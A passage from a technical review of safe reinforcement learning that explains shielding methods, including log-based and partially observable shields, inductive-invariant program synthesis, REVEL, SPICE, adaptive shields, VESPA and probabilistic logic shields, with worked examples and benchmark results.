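where s is the last state of the history h, and the sum runs over actions a and next states s′. The safest actions always count as permitted. Where the log ends, V is the lowest risk the agent can still achieve. If V at the start of the run is above the limit, the algorithm discards the new choice. In the two rooms, it accepts whichever deadly action comes first in the log and rejects the other, so the order of the log matters.

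The same construction works while the agent is running, but only if the shield stays fixed during each episode. If it could change mid-episode, the shield would allow a robot that entered the left room to take the deadly action there, because it had not yet allowed the one on the right. It would allow a robot that entered the right room to take the deadly action there for the same reason, so every run would end in lava.

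Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated models, with three kinds of agent. The results below are for a drone delivery task with a limit of 20 per cent and an agent trained only for reward.

| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% |
| Worst-case | 0% | 21% |
| Threshold on the risk added per step | 24% | 100% |
| Built between episodes | 16% | 54% |
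| Built from a log | 20% | 66% |

The threshold shield did worse still on a power-management task with a limit of 1 per cent. It permitted every choice, and the agent violated the specification in 48 per cent of runs. A lower threshold might have prevented this, but Heck and colleagues say the threshold is hard to tune. On the same task, the shield built from a log kept violations to 1 per cent and permitted 79 per cent of choices, barely more than the worst-case shield's 77 per cent.

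The new shields gain little when an agent rarely repeats itself. When the agent moved at random in the drone task, the shield built from a log was no more permissive than the worst-case one. At the 20 per cent limit, both permitted 72 per cent of choices, while a variant that ignores the history permitted 81 per cent. This may be because few random histories occur twice. The shields need modest computing resources, with memory use below 500 megabytes and even the slowest handling about 700 choices per second. However, the largest model had only about 87,000 states, which is small compared with most real systems.

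### When the robot does not know where it is

All these shields need the current state as input. Suppose the robot can't distinguish A3 from A4. East is safe in A4 but not in A3, so a worst-case shield has to block it. But if the robot first moves north, it ends up in A4 either way, because a wall keeps it there if it started in A4. The shield can then permit east.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, applies this reasoning to partially observable MDPs, where the agent's observations may not identify the state. The method tracks the belief support, the set of all states the agent could be in given its past actions and observations. After each action, it updates this set to the states that the agent could have reached from the old set and that fit the new observation. The shield permits an action only if the agent can still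 stay safe from every belief support that could result.

Building this kind of shield requires a list of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the list may include transitions that never happen, though these make the shield more cautious. A missing transition can make the shield unsafe.

Carr and colleagues trained agents on six grid tasks. Without a shield, an average of 3,153 out of 5,000 episodes ended in a violation, and with a shield none did. They also tried removing the shield after the first 1,000 episodes. When they switched it off suddenly, 1,867 episodes had violations, but when they phased it out, only 27 did. The agent had evidently learned most of the shield's restrictions, though the safety proof no longer applies once the shield is off.

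The agents that knew the belief support but had no shield still made unsafe choices. An agent can know where the robot might be without knowing what an untried action will do.

### Effects on learning speed

A shield can speed up learning by keeping early episodes from ending in a crash. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a robot that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield it couldn't crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it received the reward before it had learned anything. In another task, where the robot had to evade a pursuer, a robot moving at random reached the goal 1 per cent of the time without the shield and still only 8 per cent with it. The shield rarely blocked an action in that task, and learning hardly improved.

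Koenighofer and colleagues found a case where a moderate threshold worked best. A simulated drone had to deliver a package between buildings while wind pushed it off course with 5 per cent probability. Agents with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than an agent with no shield. With a threshold of 0, the drone had to fly all the way around the buildings, which lowered its final reward.

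Shields can also keep the agent from getting useful experience, as Hashimoto and colleagues' results for SARSA suggested. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield may prevent the agent from finding the best policy. In the 2017 grid with a moving opponent, the agent found the shortest path in only one shielded setting, where it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe choices. How the shield is integrated seems to matter about as much as the shield itself.

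A learning algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary MDPs also converges with a fixed shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. This argument does not automatically cover shields that change during training.

### Current tools

Until recently, few researchers in reinforcement learning used shields, partly because the software was awkward. Pranger and Könighofer's Python library Tempestpy, from June 2026, addresses this. The user supplies a safety formula, a threshold, and a model written in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models. The library computes the risk of every action once, before training, and then applies the shield through the standard interface that most training programs use. The user must also write a function that converts each observation into a state of the model.

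For a family of grid worlds called MiniGridSafe, the software writes the PRISM model automatically. This removes the hardest step, but only because the designers already know the rules of the simulated world. Everywhere else, somebody has to build the model by hand. Tempestpy also has to store every state individually, so it only works on small problems. Koenighofer and colleagues state that the best methods can handle billions of states, but the six-variable grid mentioned earlier has a trillion.

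### Does the model have to be right?

The most important objection to shields is that they need a correct model of the danger, which is often missing. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that this is the main downside of their method, but argue that it is unavoidable, because an agent with no prior knowledge can't know which actions are safe when that depends on the state. They add that the model need only cover what matters for safety. In the drone example, it can leave out the temperature and the delivery address, and the car's shield needed no model of the car's neural network or reward.

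This is a good answer to the complaint that shields need a complete simulator, but a less convincing one to the complaint that the model may be wrong, because a small model can still omit a crucial transition. If B4 were icy, the worst-case shield would still send the robot across it, with a calculated risk of zero when the true risk would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand per crossing. Probabilistic shields are also sensitive to errors in the probabilities. If the robot slides with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the risk of crossing row 3 is 0.04, four times what the shield was supposed to allow. That error would not affect the worst-case shield, because it uses only the list of possible transitions.

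For the newest guarantees, Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of the MDP. They expect their framework to extend to models of only the safety-relevant part, but say this will require careful treatment of the guarantees.

Even with a correct model, a shield can't protect a robot that misjudges its state. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep the robot out of every state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle. A wrong model causes a different problem in the 2017 construction. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts this as a win for the agent, because the proof covers only environments that fit the model. The shield then permits every action from that point on. An engineer who uses this construction should therefore treat such a mismatch as an alarm and switch to a backup policy, such as braking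 or landing.

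## Proofs by inductive invariant: synthesised programs and neurosymbolic policies

Pranger and Könighofer's shields store every state separately, so they can't cover a pendulum whose angle and speed vary continuously. A formula can describe infinitely many states at once, and if those states form an inductive invariant, one proof covers them all. But the proof has to establish where the controller leads from every state in the set, which is very hard when the controller is a large neural network. Researchers therefore pair the network with a short, verifiable program. The network acts as long as its actions would keep the system inside the program's invariant, and otherwise the program takes over.

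### Three conditions on a simple example

Consider a chemical reactor whose temperature is x degrees from its target. Heat speeds up the reaction, so a deviation grows by 20 per cent per minute. The controller can add or remove up to 8 degrees, and disturbances of up to 3 degrees act in either direction:

x′ = 1.2x + u + d,  with |u| ≤ 8 and |d| ≤ 3

The reactor starts within 10 degrees of the target and must stay within 30. For the program u = −0.4x, the set |x| ≤ 20 is an inductive invariant because it meets three conditions:

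1. It contains every starting state, since these all have |x| ≤ 10.
2. It contains no forbidden state, since these all have |x| > 30.
3. No single step leaves it. The next deviation is 0.8x + d, which is at most 0.8 × 20 + 3 = 19 in either direction.

The set of all permitted temperatures fails the third condition. From 30 degrees, the next deviation could be 36 − 8 + 3 = 31 even with full cooling. The set of starting states fails too, because 10 degrees could become 11. With one variable, a person can find a set between these two by trial and error, but the search needs a solver when there are several.

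### A program that imitates a network

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) automates the search for both the program and the invariant. The method starts from known equations of motion and a network already trained on the task. The algorithm uses the network as an oracle, so it can query the network's action in any state but never looks at its weights.

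The user supplies a sketch, which is a program with blanks. For the pendulum the sketch is

return θ₁ × angle + θ₂ × angular velocity

and the algorithm fills in θ₁ and θ₂ by random search. It changes both numbers slightly in a random direction, runs the program with the change added and with the change subtracted, and moves towards the version with the better score. The score falls with the distance between the program's action and the network's in each state of the run, and a large fixed penalty applies to every unsafe state. For the pendulum, the search produced −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity, which pushes against both the lean and the movement.

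A solver then looks for a polynomial E that satisfies

E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s
E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s
E(s′) ≤ E(s) for every step from s to s′ under the program

The states with E(s) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant. In barrier-function terms, −E is a barrier with η = 0. The user chooses the maximum degree of E. With two variables and degree 4, E has 15 coefficients. Any weighted average of two polynomials that satisfy the conditions also satisfies them, so the search is a convex problem that standard solvers handle efficiently.

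The solver may find no suitable polynomial even when the program is safe, for example because the invariant has a more complicated shape. The algorithm then picks one starting state, halves the region of starting states around it and tries again with a new program. Once a proof succeeds, the algorithm looks for a counterexample, which is a starting state outside the invariant, and synthesises another program and invariant for it. Each success adds a branch to the final program, until the invariants together contain every starting state. This procedure is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. It is inductive in two senses, since the program generalises from examples of the network's behaviour and an inductive invariant proves the result safe. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the loop might never finish.

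### An oscillator that needs two branches

Their worked example is the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear spring with friction. It has a position x, a velocity y and a control action a:

ẋ = y
ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

The starting states have x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. Both variables must stay between −5 and 5.

The first round produced the program a = 0.39x − 1.41y and an invariant E₁ ≤ 0, where E₁ has degree 4. The starting state x = 2.249, y = 2 lies outside this invariant, since E₁ is about 1,129 there. The second round used this counterexample to produce a = 0.88x − 2.34y and a second invariant, E₂ ≤ 0. At the same state E₂ is about −164, so the new invariant contains it. The two invariants together contain all the starting states, and the final program is:

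- If E₁(x, y) ≤ 0, return 0.39x − 1.41y.
- Otherwise, if E₂(x, y) ≤ 0, return 0.88x − 2.34y.

Both branches mainly add friction. The first changes the friction term in the equation of motion from −0.6y to −2.01y, and the second changes it to −2.94y.

At deployment, the program and its invariants form a shield around the network. At every step, the shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state is in one of the invariants, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it uses the program's action instead. Some of the rejected actions may be safe, because a state outside the invariants is only one that has not been proved safe.

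### Results on 15 benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues found a program and an invariant for all 15 of their control tasks. They ran each network 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, both with and without the shield. In seven tasks the network alone never failed and the shield never intervened, so those simulations say little about the shield's value. The other eight are more informative:

| Task | State variables | Unsafe cases without shield | Interventions with shield | Extra running time |
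|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Filtered oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The shield prevented every violation. It increased running time by 2 to 21 per cent across all 15 tasks. The pendulum here had to stay within 23 degrees of upright, and its program needed three branches. The shield intervened in 65 of five million decisions, so the network was in control almost all the time.

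The filtered oscillator, a different system from the Duffing oscillator, was much harder for its network, which often hovered around the safety limit. The shield intervened in 1.9 per cent of decisions, and 74 per cent of those interventions prevented an unsafe action. The rest, roughly 24,000, were unnecessary. Zhu and colleagues attribute these to the large penalty on unsafe states during synthesis, which made the program overly cautious.

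The program is provably safe without the network, but on its own it was slower than the shielded network on all 15 tasks. It took an average of 1,913 steps to settle the cart-pole, compared with 681 for the shielded network. The network also made it easier to find a program. Zhu and colleagues failed to train a linear controller directly for a pendulum with a weak motor, despite much tuning, but they quickly found one that worked when they had a network for it to imitate.

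The degree of the polynomial affects whether the solver finds an invariant and how many interventions are needed. For the pendulum, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. Raising the degree to 8 reduced interventions from 40,542 to 30,787, because the invariant contained more states. Both counts are far above the 65 in the main pendulum experiment, which also used degree 4, so the experiments must have differed in something other than degree. For the eight-car platoon, the solver ran out of time at degree 8. A polynomial in 16 variables can have 4,845 coefficients at degree 4 and 735,471 at degree 8.

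### What the 2019 proof does not cover

The proof covers deployment but not training. The algorithm needs a trained network to imitate, so the agent has already done its risky exploration by the time the shield exists. This is acceptable if training takes place in a simulator.

The proof also applies to a simplified model, in which Zhu and colleagues replace functions such as the sine with polynomials and treat motion as a series of short straight steps. This makes little difference near upright. The approximation sin θ ≈ θ − θ³/6 is off by about 0.02 per cent at 23 degrees, but by 7.5 per cent at 90 degrees. The method can allow for disturbances if they have known limits, but they suggest estimating those limits by fitting a normal distribution to data. A normal distribution has no largest value, so any limit taken from it holds only with some probability, and the worst-case guarantee becomes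 a statistical one.

If the environment changes in a known way, the engineer can keep the network and synthesise a new shield. When the pendulum's mass increased by 0.3 kilograms, the old network failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. The new shield prevented all the failures and took 581 seconds to compute, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. When the self-driving car had to avoid a new obstacle, the new shield also worked but intervened 108,320 times. This approach can't help with changes that go undetected.

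### REVEL: verified exploration during training

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, extend the guarantee to training. Their method, REVEL, starts from a simple safe program that an engineer writes by hand, together with its invariant. Throughout training the agent follows the policy

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise

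where f is the network, g is the program and φ is the program's invariant. P#(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow action a in the worst case.

Suppose the reactor is 18 degrees too hot and the network's action is −4. The next deviation could be anywhere from 14.6 to 20.6 degrees. Part of that range is outside the invariant |x| ≤ 20, so the program's action of −7.2 replaces the network's. If the network's action were −5, the range would be 13.6 to 19.6 degrees, which is within the invariant, so the system would use the network's action. As with the earlier shields, this works even if the network is untrained.

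A very cautious first program could keep the agent out of states that the best policy needs to visit, so REVEL improves the program as well, by repeating three steps:

1. Lift: train a network f to imitate the current program g, so that the combined policy starts out behaving like the program.
2. Update: improve f with an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm while g and φ stay fixed. Every policy in this step is safe, however f changes.
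3. Project: find a new program close to the improved policy, together with an invariant that proves the program safe.

Projection is the hard step because a program that merely imitates the network may be unsafe. Each program has several linear rules, one for each region of the state space. REVEL can split a region in two to let the program follow the network more closely. Within each region, it moves the rule's coefficients towards the network's behaviour, but only within a range it has proved safe.

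For the reactor, the rule might be u = −kx. With the invariant |x| ≤ 20, every k between 0.35 and 0.4 is provably safe. A smaller k could let a 20-degree deviation grow, and a larger one would require more than 8 degrees of cooling. If imitating the network would give k = 0.3, the algorithm moves k back to 0.35. It proves such a range safe by running the worst-case model on whole intervals of states and coefficients instead of single values. This technique, called abstract interpretation, covers every state the system can reach and may also include some it can't.

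REVEL never has to verify the network itself. Anderson and colleagues report that the best available tools failed to verify any of their networks within half an hour, so verifying networks during training would have been far too slow.

### The regret bound

Anderson and colleagues also bound the expected regret, which is how much worse the programs are on average than the best program of the permitted form:

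E[(1/T) Σ J(gᵢ)] − J(g*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L_J ζ)

J is the expected total cost of the task, gᵢ is the program after cycle i, g* is the best program and T is the number of cycles. σ² is the variance of the noise in the gradient estimates, ε is the error in the projection step and β is the bias from sampling. L_J describes how smoothly J changes, and ζ bounds the probability that the program overrides the network.

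More cycles reduce only the 1/T term. The experiments created five new programs per run, and at T = 5 the factor √(1/T) is still 0.45. The last term appears because the network learns nothing from a step in which the program acted, so frequent interventions slow training.

This bound gives only modest support to the method. It assumes that J is convex over the space of policies, which is true of few realistic control tasks. The published proof also has a gap. It bounds the term for the correlation between interventions and gradients by a constant, but omits that constant from the final result. The proof can be repaired, but the term then shrinks with √ζ, not ζ. At an intervention rate of 1 per cent, √ζ is 0.1, ten times as large as ζ. None of this affects safety, which depends on the invariant and not on how well the agent learns.

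### Comparison with CPO, DDPG and a fixed program

Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with CPO and with DDPG, a standard algorithm to which they added a penalty for violations, on ten tasks with five random seeds. The table gives the average number of violations per training run for the two baselines, and the share of REVEL's computing time spent finding new programs and invariants.

| Task | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL time on shield synthesis |
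|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 74% |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 91% |
| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95% |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93% |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 97% |
| Obstacle to one side | 12.4 | 1.0 | 87% |
| Obstacle in the way | 96 | 118.6 | 83% |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 79% |

CPO and DDPG each had violations on eight of the ten tasks. The paper's table of violations covers only these two baselines, and for REVEL, Anderson and colleagues rely on the proof instead.

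The comparison is slightly unfair to CPO, which aims only to keep expected cost within a budget. Anderson and colleagues set that budget to 1 per episode, and most tasks ran for at least 1,000 episodes. If each violation costs 1, CPO stayed within its budget on average in eight tasks, including cruise control, where it had 673 violations. It exceeded the budget badly only on the noisy road and the pendulum. The experiment also used the CPO code from OpenAI's Safety Gym, which produced about twice the costs of newer code in Ji and colleagues' tests. Still, 673 crashes would be unacceptable in any application that requires zero violations.

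REVEL achieved safety with little loss in task performance. It matched or beat DDPG on seven of the ten tasks, and it outperformed CPO on four tasks and did slightly worse on two.

A more revealing test compared REVEL with an otherwise identical version that never updated the original program. Full REVEL did better on four of the ten tasks, and by a wide margin on the mountain car and the noisy road. In cruise control, where the agent has to follow another car closely, the agent with the fixed program slowed down first and kept the largest gap. The REVEL agent closed the gap faster and braked later without crashing, while the DDPG and CPO agents hit the car in front. This is good evidence that updating the program makes the agent less cautious, though the original program was apparently good enough on most tasks.

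The updates are slow. On the two-dimensional noisy road, computing five new programs took about seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes. Updates were faster on the pendulum and cruise-control tasks because their safety rules are simple.

### Hand-built models and limited time

REVEL needs a worst-case model in advance, and Anderson and colleagues built one by hand for each task. Where the physics included a sine, they bounded it above and below with straight-line segments and let the worst case lie anywhere between them. They also had to limit the noise, because unbounded noise has no worst case. In the cruise-control task, they drew the other car's acceleration from a truncated normal distribution. The model doesn't change during training, so REVEL can learn to act better under the model's assumptions but can't correct them.

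The guarantee in the experiments is also weaker than an inductive invariant would normally provide. For each task, Anderson and colleagues guarantee only that no violation occurs within a fixed number of steps from any state in φ. The count restarts whenever the system returns to φ, but the guarantee lapses if the program remains in control and the system stays outside φ for more than that number of steps. This may be enough for training episodes of 100 or 200 steps, but a reactor that has to run for months needs a set of states that it never leaves.

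They warn, too, that users who specify the environment or the safety rule badly may feel safer than they should.

### Learning the model during exploration

*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) removes the need for a hand-built model. Its method, SPICE, learns a model of a single time step and updates it with data the agent collects while the shield protects it. SPICE uses this model to derive the weakest precondition for safety, the least restrictive condition on the next few actions that keeps the system safe.

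Suppose the learned model of the reactor is x′ = 1.2x + u. To keep the next two temperatures from exceeding 30 degrees above target, the actions u₁ and u₂ must satisfy

1.2x + u₁ ≤ 30  and  1.44x + 1.2u₁ + u₂ ≤ 30

The second inequality comes from substituting the model into itself, so the agent needs only enough data to learn a one-step model, even when the shield looks several steps ahead. But the guarantee depends on the learned model's accuracy. In this example the model ignores disturbances, so two actions that barely satisfy the inequalities could lead to a violation. Looking a few steps ahead also doesn't ensure that a safe action will exist afterwards, whereas an inductive invariant would.

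*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the invariant and lets only certain numbers in it depend on data. An expert writes a model with unknown quantities and proves the shield safe for any valid bounds on them. While the system runs, measurements tighten the bounds, which makes the shield less restrictive without requiring a new proof.

One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point e on a track of unknown slope. The train has position x and speed v, and its brakes slow it at a rate B on level track. The slope adds an acceleration f(x), which is positive downhill and never exceeds a known limit F. Without any measurements, the train may need a distance of

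D = v² / (2(B − F))

to stop. At 30 metres per second, with B = 1 and F = 0.3, this is 643 metres. The shield must therefore start braking at least that far from e, even if the track is level.

Now suppose that measurements show that f is at most y at the train's current position, and that f changes by at most k per metre. Over the next D metres, f can't exceed y + kD, so the train can stop within

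v² / (2(B − min(F, y + kD)))

With y = 0.076 and k = 0.0001, the distance falls to 524 metres, so the shield can let the train keep its speed for longer without loss of safety.

The bound y comes from noisy measurements ωᵢ at earlier positions xᵢ. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − ε

f(x) ≤ Σ λᵢ(ωᵢ + k|x − xᵢ|) + σ z_ε √(Σ λᵢ²)

where the weights λᵢ add up to 1 and z_ε is the number of standard deviations that normal noise exceeds with probability ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z_ε is about 5.6. One measurement with σ = 0.1 would add a margin of 0.56, which is larger than F and therefore useless. With 100 equally weighted measurements, the margin shrinks to 0.056. If they lie 200 metres away on average, the distance adds another 0.02. On level track the measurements average about zero, which gives the value of 0.076 above.

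Each such calculation may be wrong with probability ε, which the shield deducts from a safety budget. With a total budget of 10⁻⁶, the agent can make 100 updates at ε = 10⁻⁸. After that, the shield still works, using the existing bounds and the limit F. The agent can learn how to use the budget, since a poor choice makes the shield more restrictive but not less safe.

Two rules prevent the agent from selecting favourable data. It has to choose the weights without seeing the measured values, and it can't use the same measurement in two control cycles. Otherwise it could measure the slope 50 times and keep only the lowest result.

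The main theorem states that a run of any length that starts in a safe state contains no violation with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the whole budget. This guarantee holds during both training and deployment. It is weaker than REVEL's, but the shield can adapt to a particular track. The theorem still requires a correct form for the equations of motion, valid values for F and k, and noise that follows the assumed distribution.

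### Training on failed proofs

One can try to train an unsafe network until the proof succeeds, instead of overriding it. *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022) does this for programs that contain a neural network. This is difficult because a small change in the network's output can switch the program to a different branch, and the gradients usually used for training don't exist at the point where it switches.

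Their example has an input x between −5 and 5 and a network output y. If y ≤ 1, the program sets z = x + 10, and otherwise it sets z = x − 5. The safety rule is z ≤ 1. Suppose y can lie anywhere between −2 and 2. The first branch then gives z between 5 and 15, which is always unsafe, and the second gives z between −10 and 0, which is always safe. The method assigns each branch a probability equal to its share of the interval for y, so the unsafe branch gets 0.75.

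The training loss is the expected unsafety over the branches, C = Σ p(τ) U(τ), where p(τ) is the probability of path τ through the program and U(τ) measures how unsafe the path is at worst. Its gradient has two parts:

∇C = E[∇U(τ)] + E[U(τ) ∇log p(τ)]

The first part makes each path safer, and the second makes unsafe paths less likely. In the example only the second part helps, because z = x + 10 is unsafe whatever the network does. Training therefore pushes y above 1, towards the safe branch.

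If C is zero, the program is provably safe. In practice the algorithm estimates C from a sample of paths, and Yang and Chaudhuri warn that a low estimate does not prove the program safe. An unsafe path with probability 0.001 would be missing from about 90 per cent of samples of 100 paths. The method learns from a fixed data set rather than by trial and error, so it can make components safer before deployment but is not a method of safe exploration.

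*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, but ends each round with an actual verification. Its policies are decision trees, which compare one state variable at a time with a threshold and so divide the state space into boxes with one action each. The verifier carries boxes of possible states forward through the known dynamics until one reaches a forbidden state. On the cart-pole, VESPA then traces that box back ten steps, to a point where the agent may still be able to avoid the failure, and starts half of the next training episodes there. VESPA thus uses a counterexample to retrain the existing policy, whereas Zhu and colleagues use one to add a branch.

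The verifier finds failures that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. One tree had a near-perfect average reward on the cart-pole but broke the safety rule within 200 steps from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01 per cent chance of including one of these states.

König and colleagues measured how much the counterexamples help by running the same loop with ordinary starting states instead. On the cart-pole, retraining raised the average number of steps they could prove safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7 with counterexamples and at least 85.2 without. After three rounds, the runs with counterexamples were ahead in 26 of 48 matched pairs and behind in five, so the counterexamples seem to speed up progress. But the researchers could not prove any policy safe for the full 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The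 average reward also fell from 496 to 423.

On the mountain car, 53 of 60 runs with counterexamples ended with a complete proof, compared with 46 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. König and colleagues proved that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps, not that it avoids harm on the way, though they call these policies safe. VESPA needs known dynamics and doesn't protect the agent while it trains, so it is an alternative to the 2019 method for deployment but not to REVEL.

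## Experiments with logical rules inside a neural policy

VESPA and REVEL are both given the state as a list of numbers, such as a position and a speed. A robot with a camera has to work out from an image whether there is an obstacle on its left, and it may get this wrong. In some neurosymbolic methods, people therefore write the safety rules in logic, and a neural network supplies the facts that the rules need, often with a probability attached. The evidence for these methods comes mainly from controlled experiments in simulation, and their theorems provide weaker guarantees than those for classical shields or REVEL.

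### Probabilistic logic shields

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, write the rules in ProbLog, a programming language in which a fact can be true with some probability. Each program combines the policy's action probabilities, the sensor facts and the safety rules. One rule might be

crash :- act(left), ghost(left)

where ":-" means "if", so the agent crashes if it moves left and there is a ghost on the left. ProbLog goes through the possible combinations of true and false facts and adds up the probabilities of those in which the agent doesn't crash. This gives P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the policy π to

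π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(safe | s, a) is the average safety of the original policy.

One example program has three actions. The sensor network assigns a probability of 0.8 to a ghost on the left and 0.1 to one on the right.

| Action | π | P(safe) | π × P(safe) | π⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Left | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
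| Right | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.5, so the original policy has a 50 per cent risk of crashing. Under the new policy, the probability of safety is 0.4 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.2 + 0.36 × 0.9 = 0.772, so the risk falls to about 23 per cent.

Yang and colleagues prove that this step never makes a policy less safe, as measured by the program's own probabilities. The improvement in safety equals the variance of P(safe | s, a) under π divided by its mean, so the shield changes nothing if all actions are equally dangerous.

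A hard shield would round the sensor readings to 1 and 0 and block "left" completely. The agent would then stay or go right with equal probability, with a crash risk of only 5 per cent. The probabilistic shield is safer when a real danger gets rounded down to 0. If the probability of a ghost on the left were 0.4, the hard shield would round it to 0, and the crash risk would be 26 per cent, compared with 22 per cent under the probabilistic shield.

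### The safety term

The shield only multiplies probabilities, so a policy that strongly favours one action can outweigh it. If π chose "left" with probability 0.99 and split the rest equally, π⁺ would still go left 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary training could well produce such a policy if there were a large reward on the left.

Yang and colleagues therefore add a loss, −log P(safe | s), computed for the shielded policy. It is 0.26 for the policy in the table and 1.45 for the overconfident one. The full method, probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), moves the network's weights in the direction

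E[Σ Ψₜ ∇log π⁺(aₜ | sₜ) + α ∇log P(safe | sₜ)]

where Ψₜ estimates the return and α sets the weight of safety. The published formula has a minus sign before α, which suits a loss to be minimised but not a return to be maximised.

These gradients exist because the output of a ProbLog program changes smoothly with the probabilities in it. The program also rates every available action, so the agent can learn that "left" is dangerous without going left.

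### Results in three games

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG on three games, with two versions of each. In Stars, the agent collects stars and must avoid stationary fires. In Pacman the fires move, and in Car Racing the car must stay off the grass. They trained every agent for 600,000 steps with five seeds. The baselines were PPO, a hard shield, and a variant of that shield that accepts any action with a small probability ε. The table gives violations over all of training with noisy sensors, scaled so that 1 is the maximum chosen for each task.

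| Task | PPO | Hard shield | Hard shield with ε | PLPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random moves | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smooth track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curly track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

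PLPG had the fewest violations on four tasks and tied for the fewest on a fifth, with rewards similar to those of the other agents. Its violations were still far from zero. In Pacman with one ghost, a score of 1 means 7,000 violations, so PLPG's score of 0.65 means about 4,550.

Yang and colleagues' results give little support for their claim that rounding the sensor values partly explains the hard shield's poor record. The hard shield's average score (lower is better) was 0.55 with noisy sensors and 0.58 with perfect ones, so noise did it no measurable harm. The safety term seems to matter more. With noisy sensors, the probabilistic shield averaged 0.33 with the safety term and 0.49 without it, slightly worse than the 0.46 of the hard shield with ε. Much of PLPG's advantage therefore comes from combining a penalty on predicted danger with a shield that passes gradients to the policy.

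The Car Racing rules also have a gap, because the sensors detect only where there is grass and the car's inertia can carry it off the track after a correct decision. Even with perfect sensors, the hard shield had more violations than PPO on both tracks. PLPG did better, though its rules had the same gap.

### No guarantee for a single step

A probabilistic logic shield gives no worst-case guarantee, because an action with any chance of being safe keeps some probability. Chatterji and Acar (2024) state in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the method doesn't guarantee safety at each step and only makes the policy safer in expectation. A designer can get a hard shield by setting P(safe) to exactly 0 for every forbidden action, but that requires certainty about the facts.

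Chatterji and Acar extended the shields to Q-learning and to several agents, and used them to enforce cooperation as well as to prevent harm. In one game, two agents can hunt a stag together or harvest plants alone, and hunting a stag alone earns a penalty. A strict shield raised successful hunts from 0.09 to 77 per episode, but penalties for hunting alone also doubled, from 5.5 to 11. The agents' behaviour was 95 per cent safe by the shield's measure, which shows only that they followed the rule as written.

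### Looking further ahead

The basic shield evaluates one step at a time. Yang and colleagues tried longer horizons in Pacman by adding the ghosts' possible moves to the program. Going from one step to three reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.57, but the time for one evaluation rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. At four steps, one evaluation took 27 seconds, which was too slow for training.

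Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this cost by learning long-term safety from experience. Their agent chooses among options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as "go left to the next intersection". The safety of an option o is the expected product of the safety of its steps:

P(safe | s, o) = E[Π P(safe | sₜ, aₜ)]

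If an option has five steps and each is safe with probability 0.9, the whole option is safe with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. A one-step shield would use only the 0.9 probability for a single step.

A second network, the safety critic, learns this product without a model of the environment. After each step from s to s′, it moves its estimate towards

P(safe | s, a) · [β + (1 − β) · P̂(safe | s′, o)]

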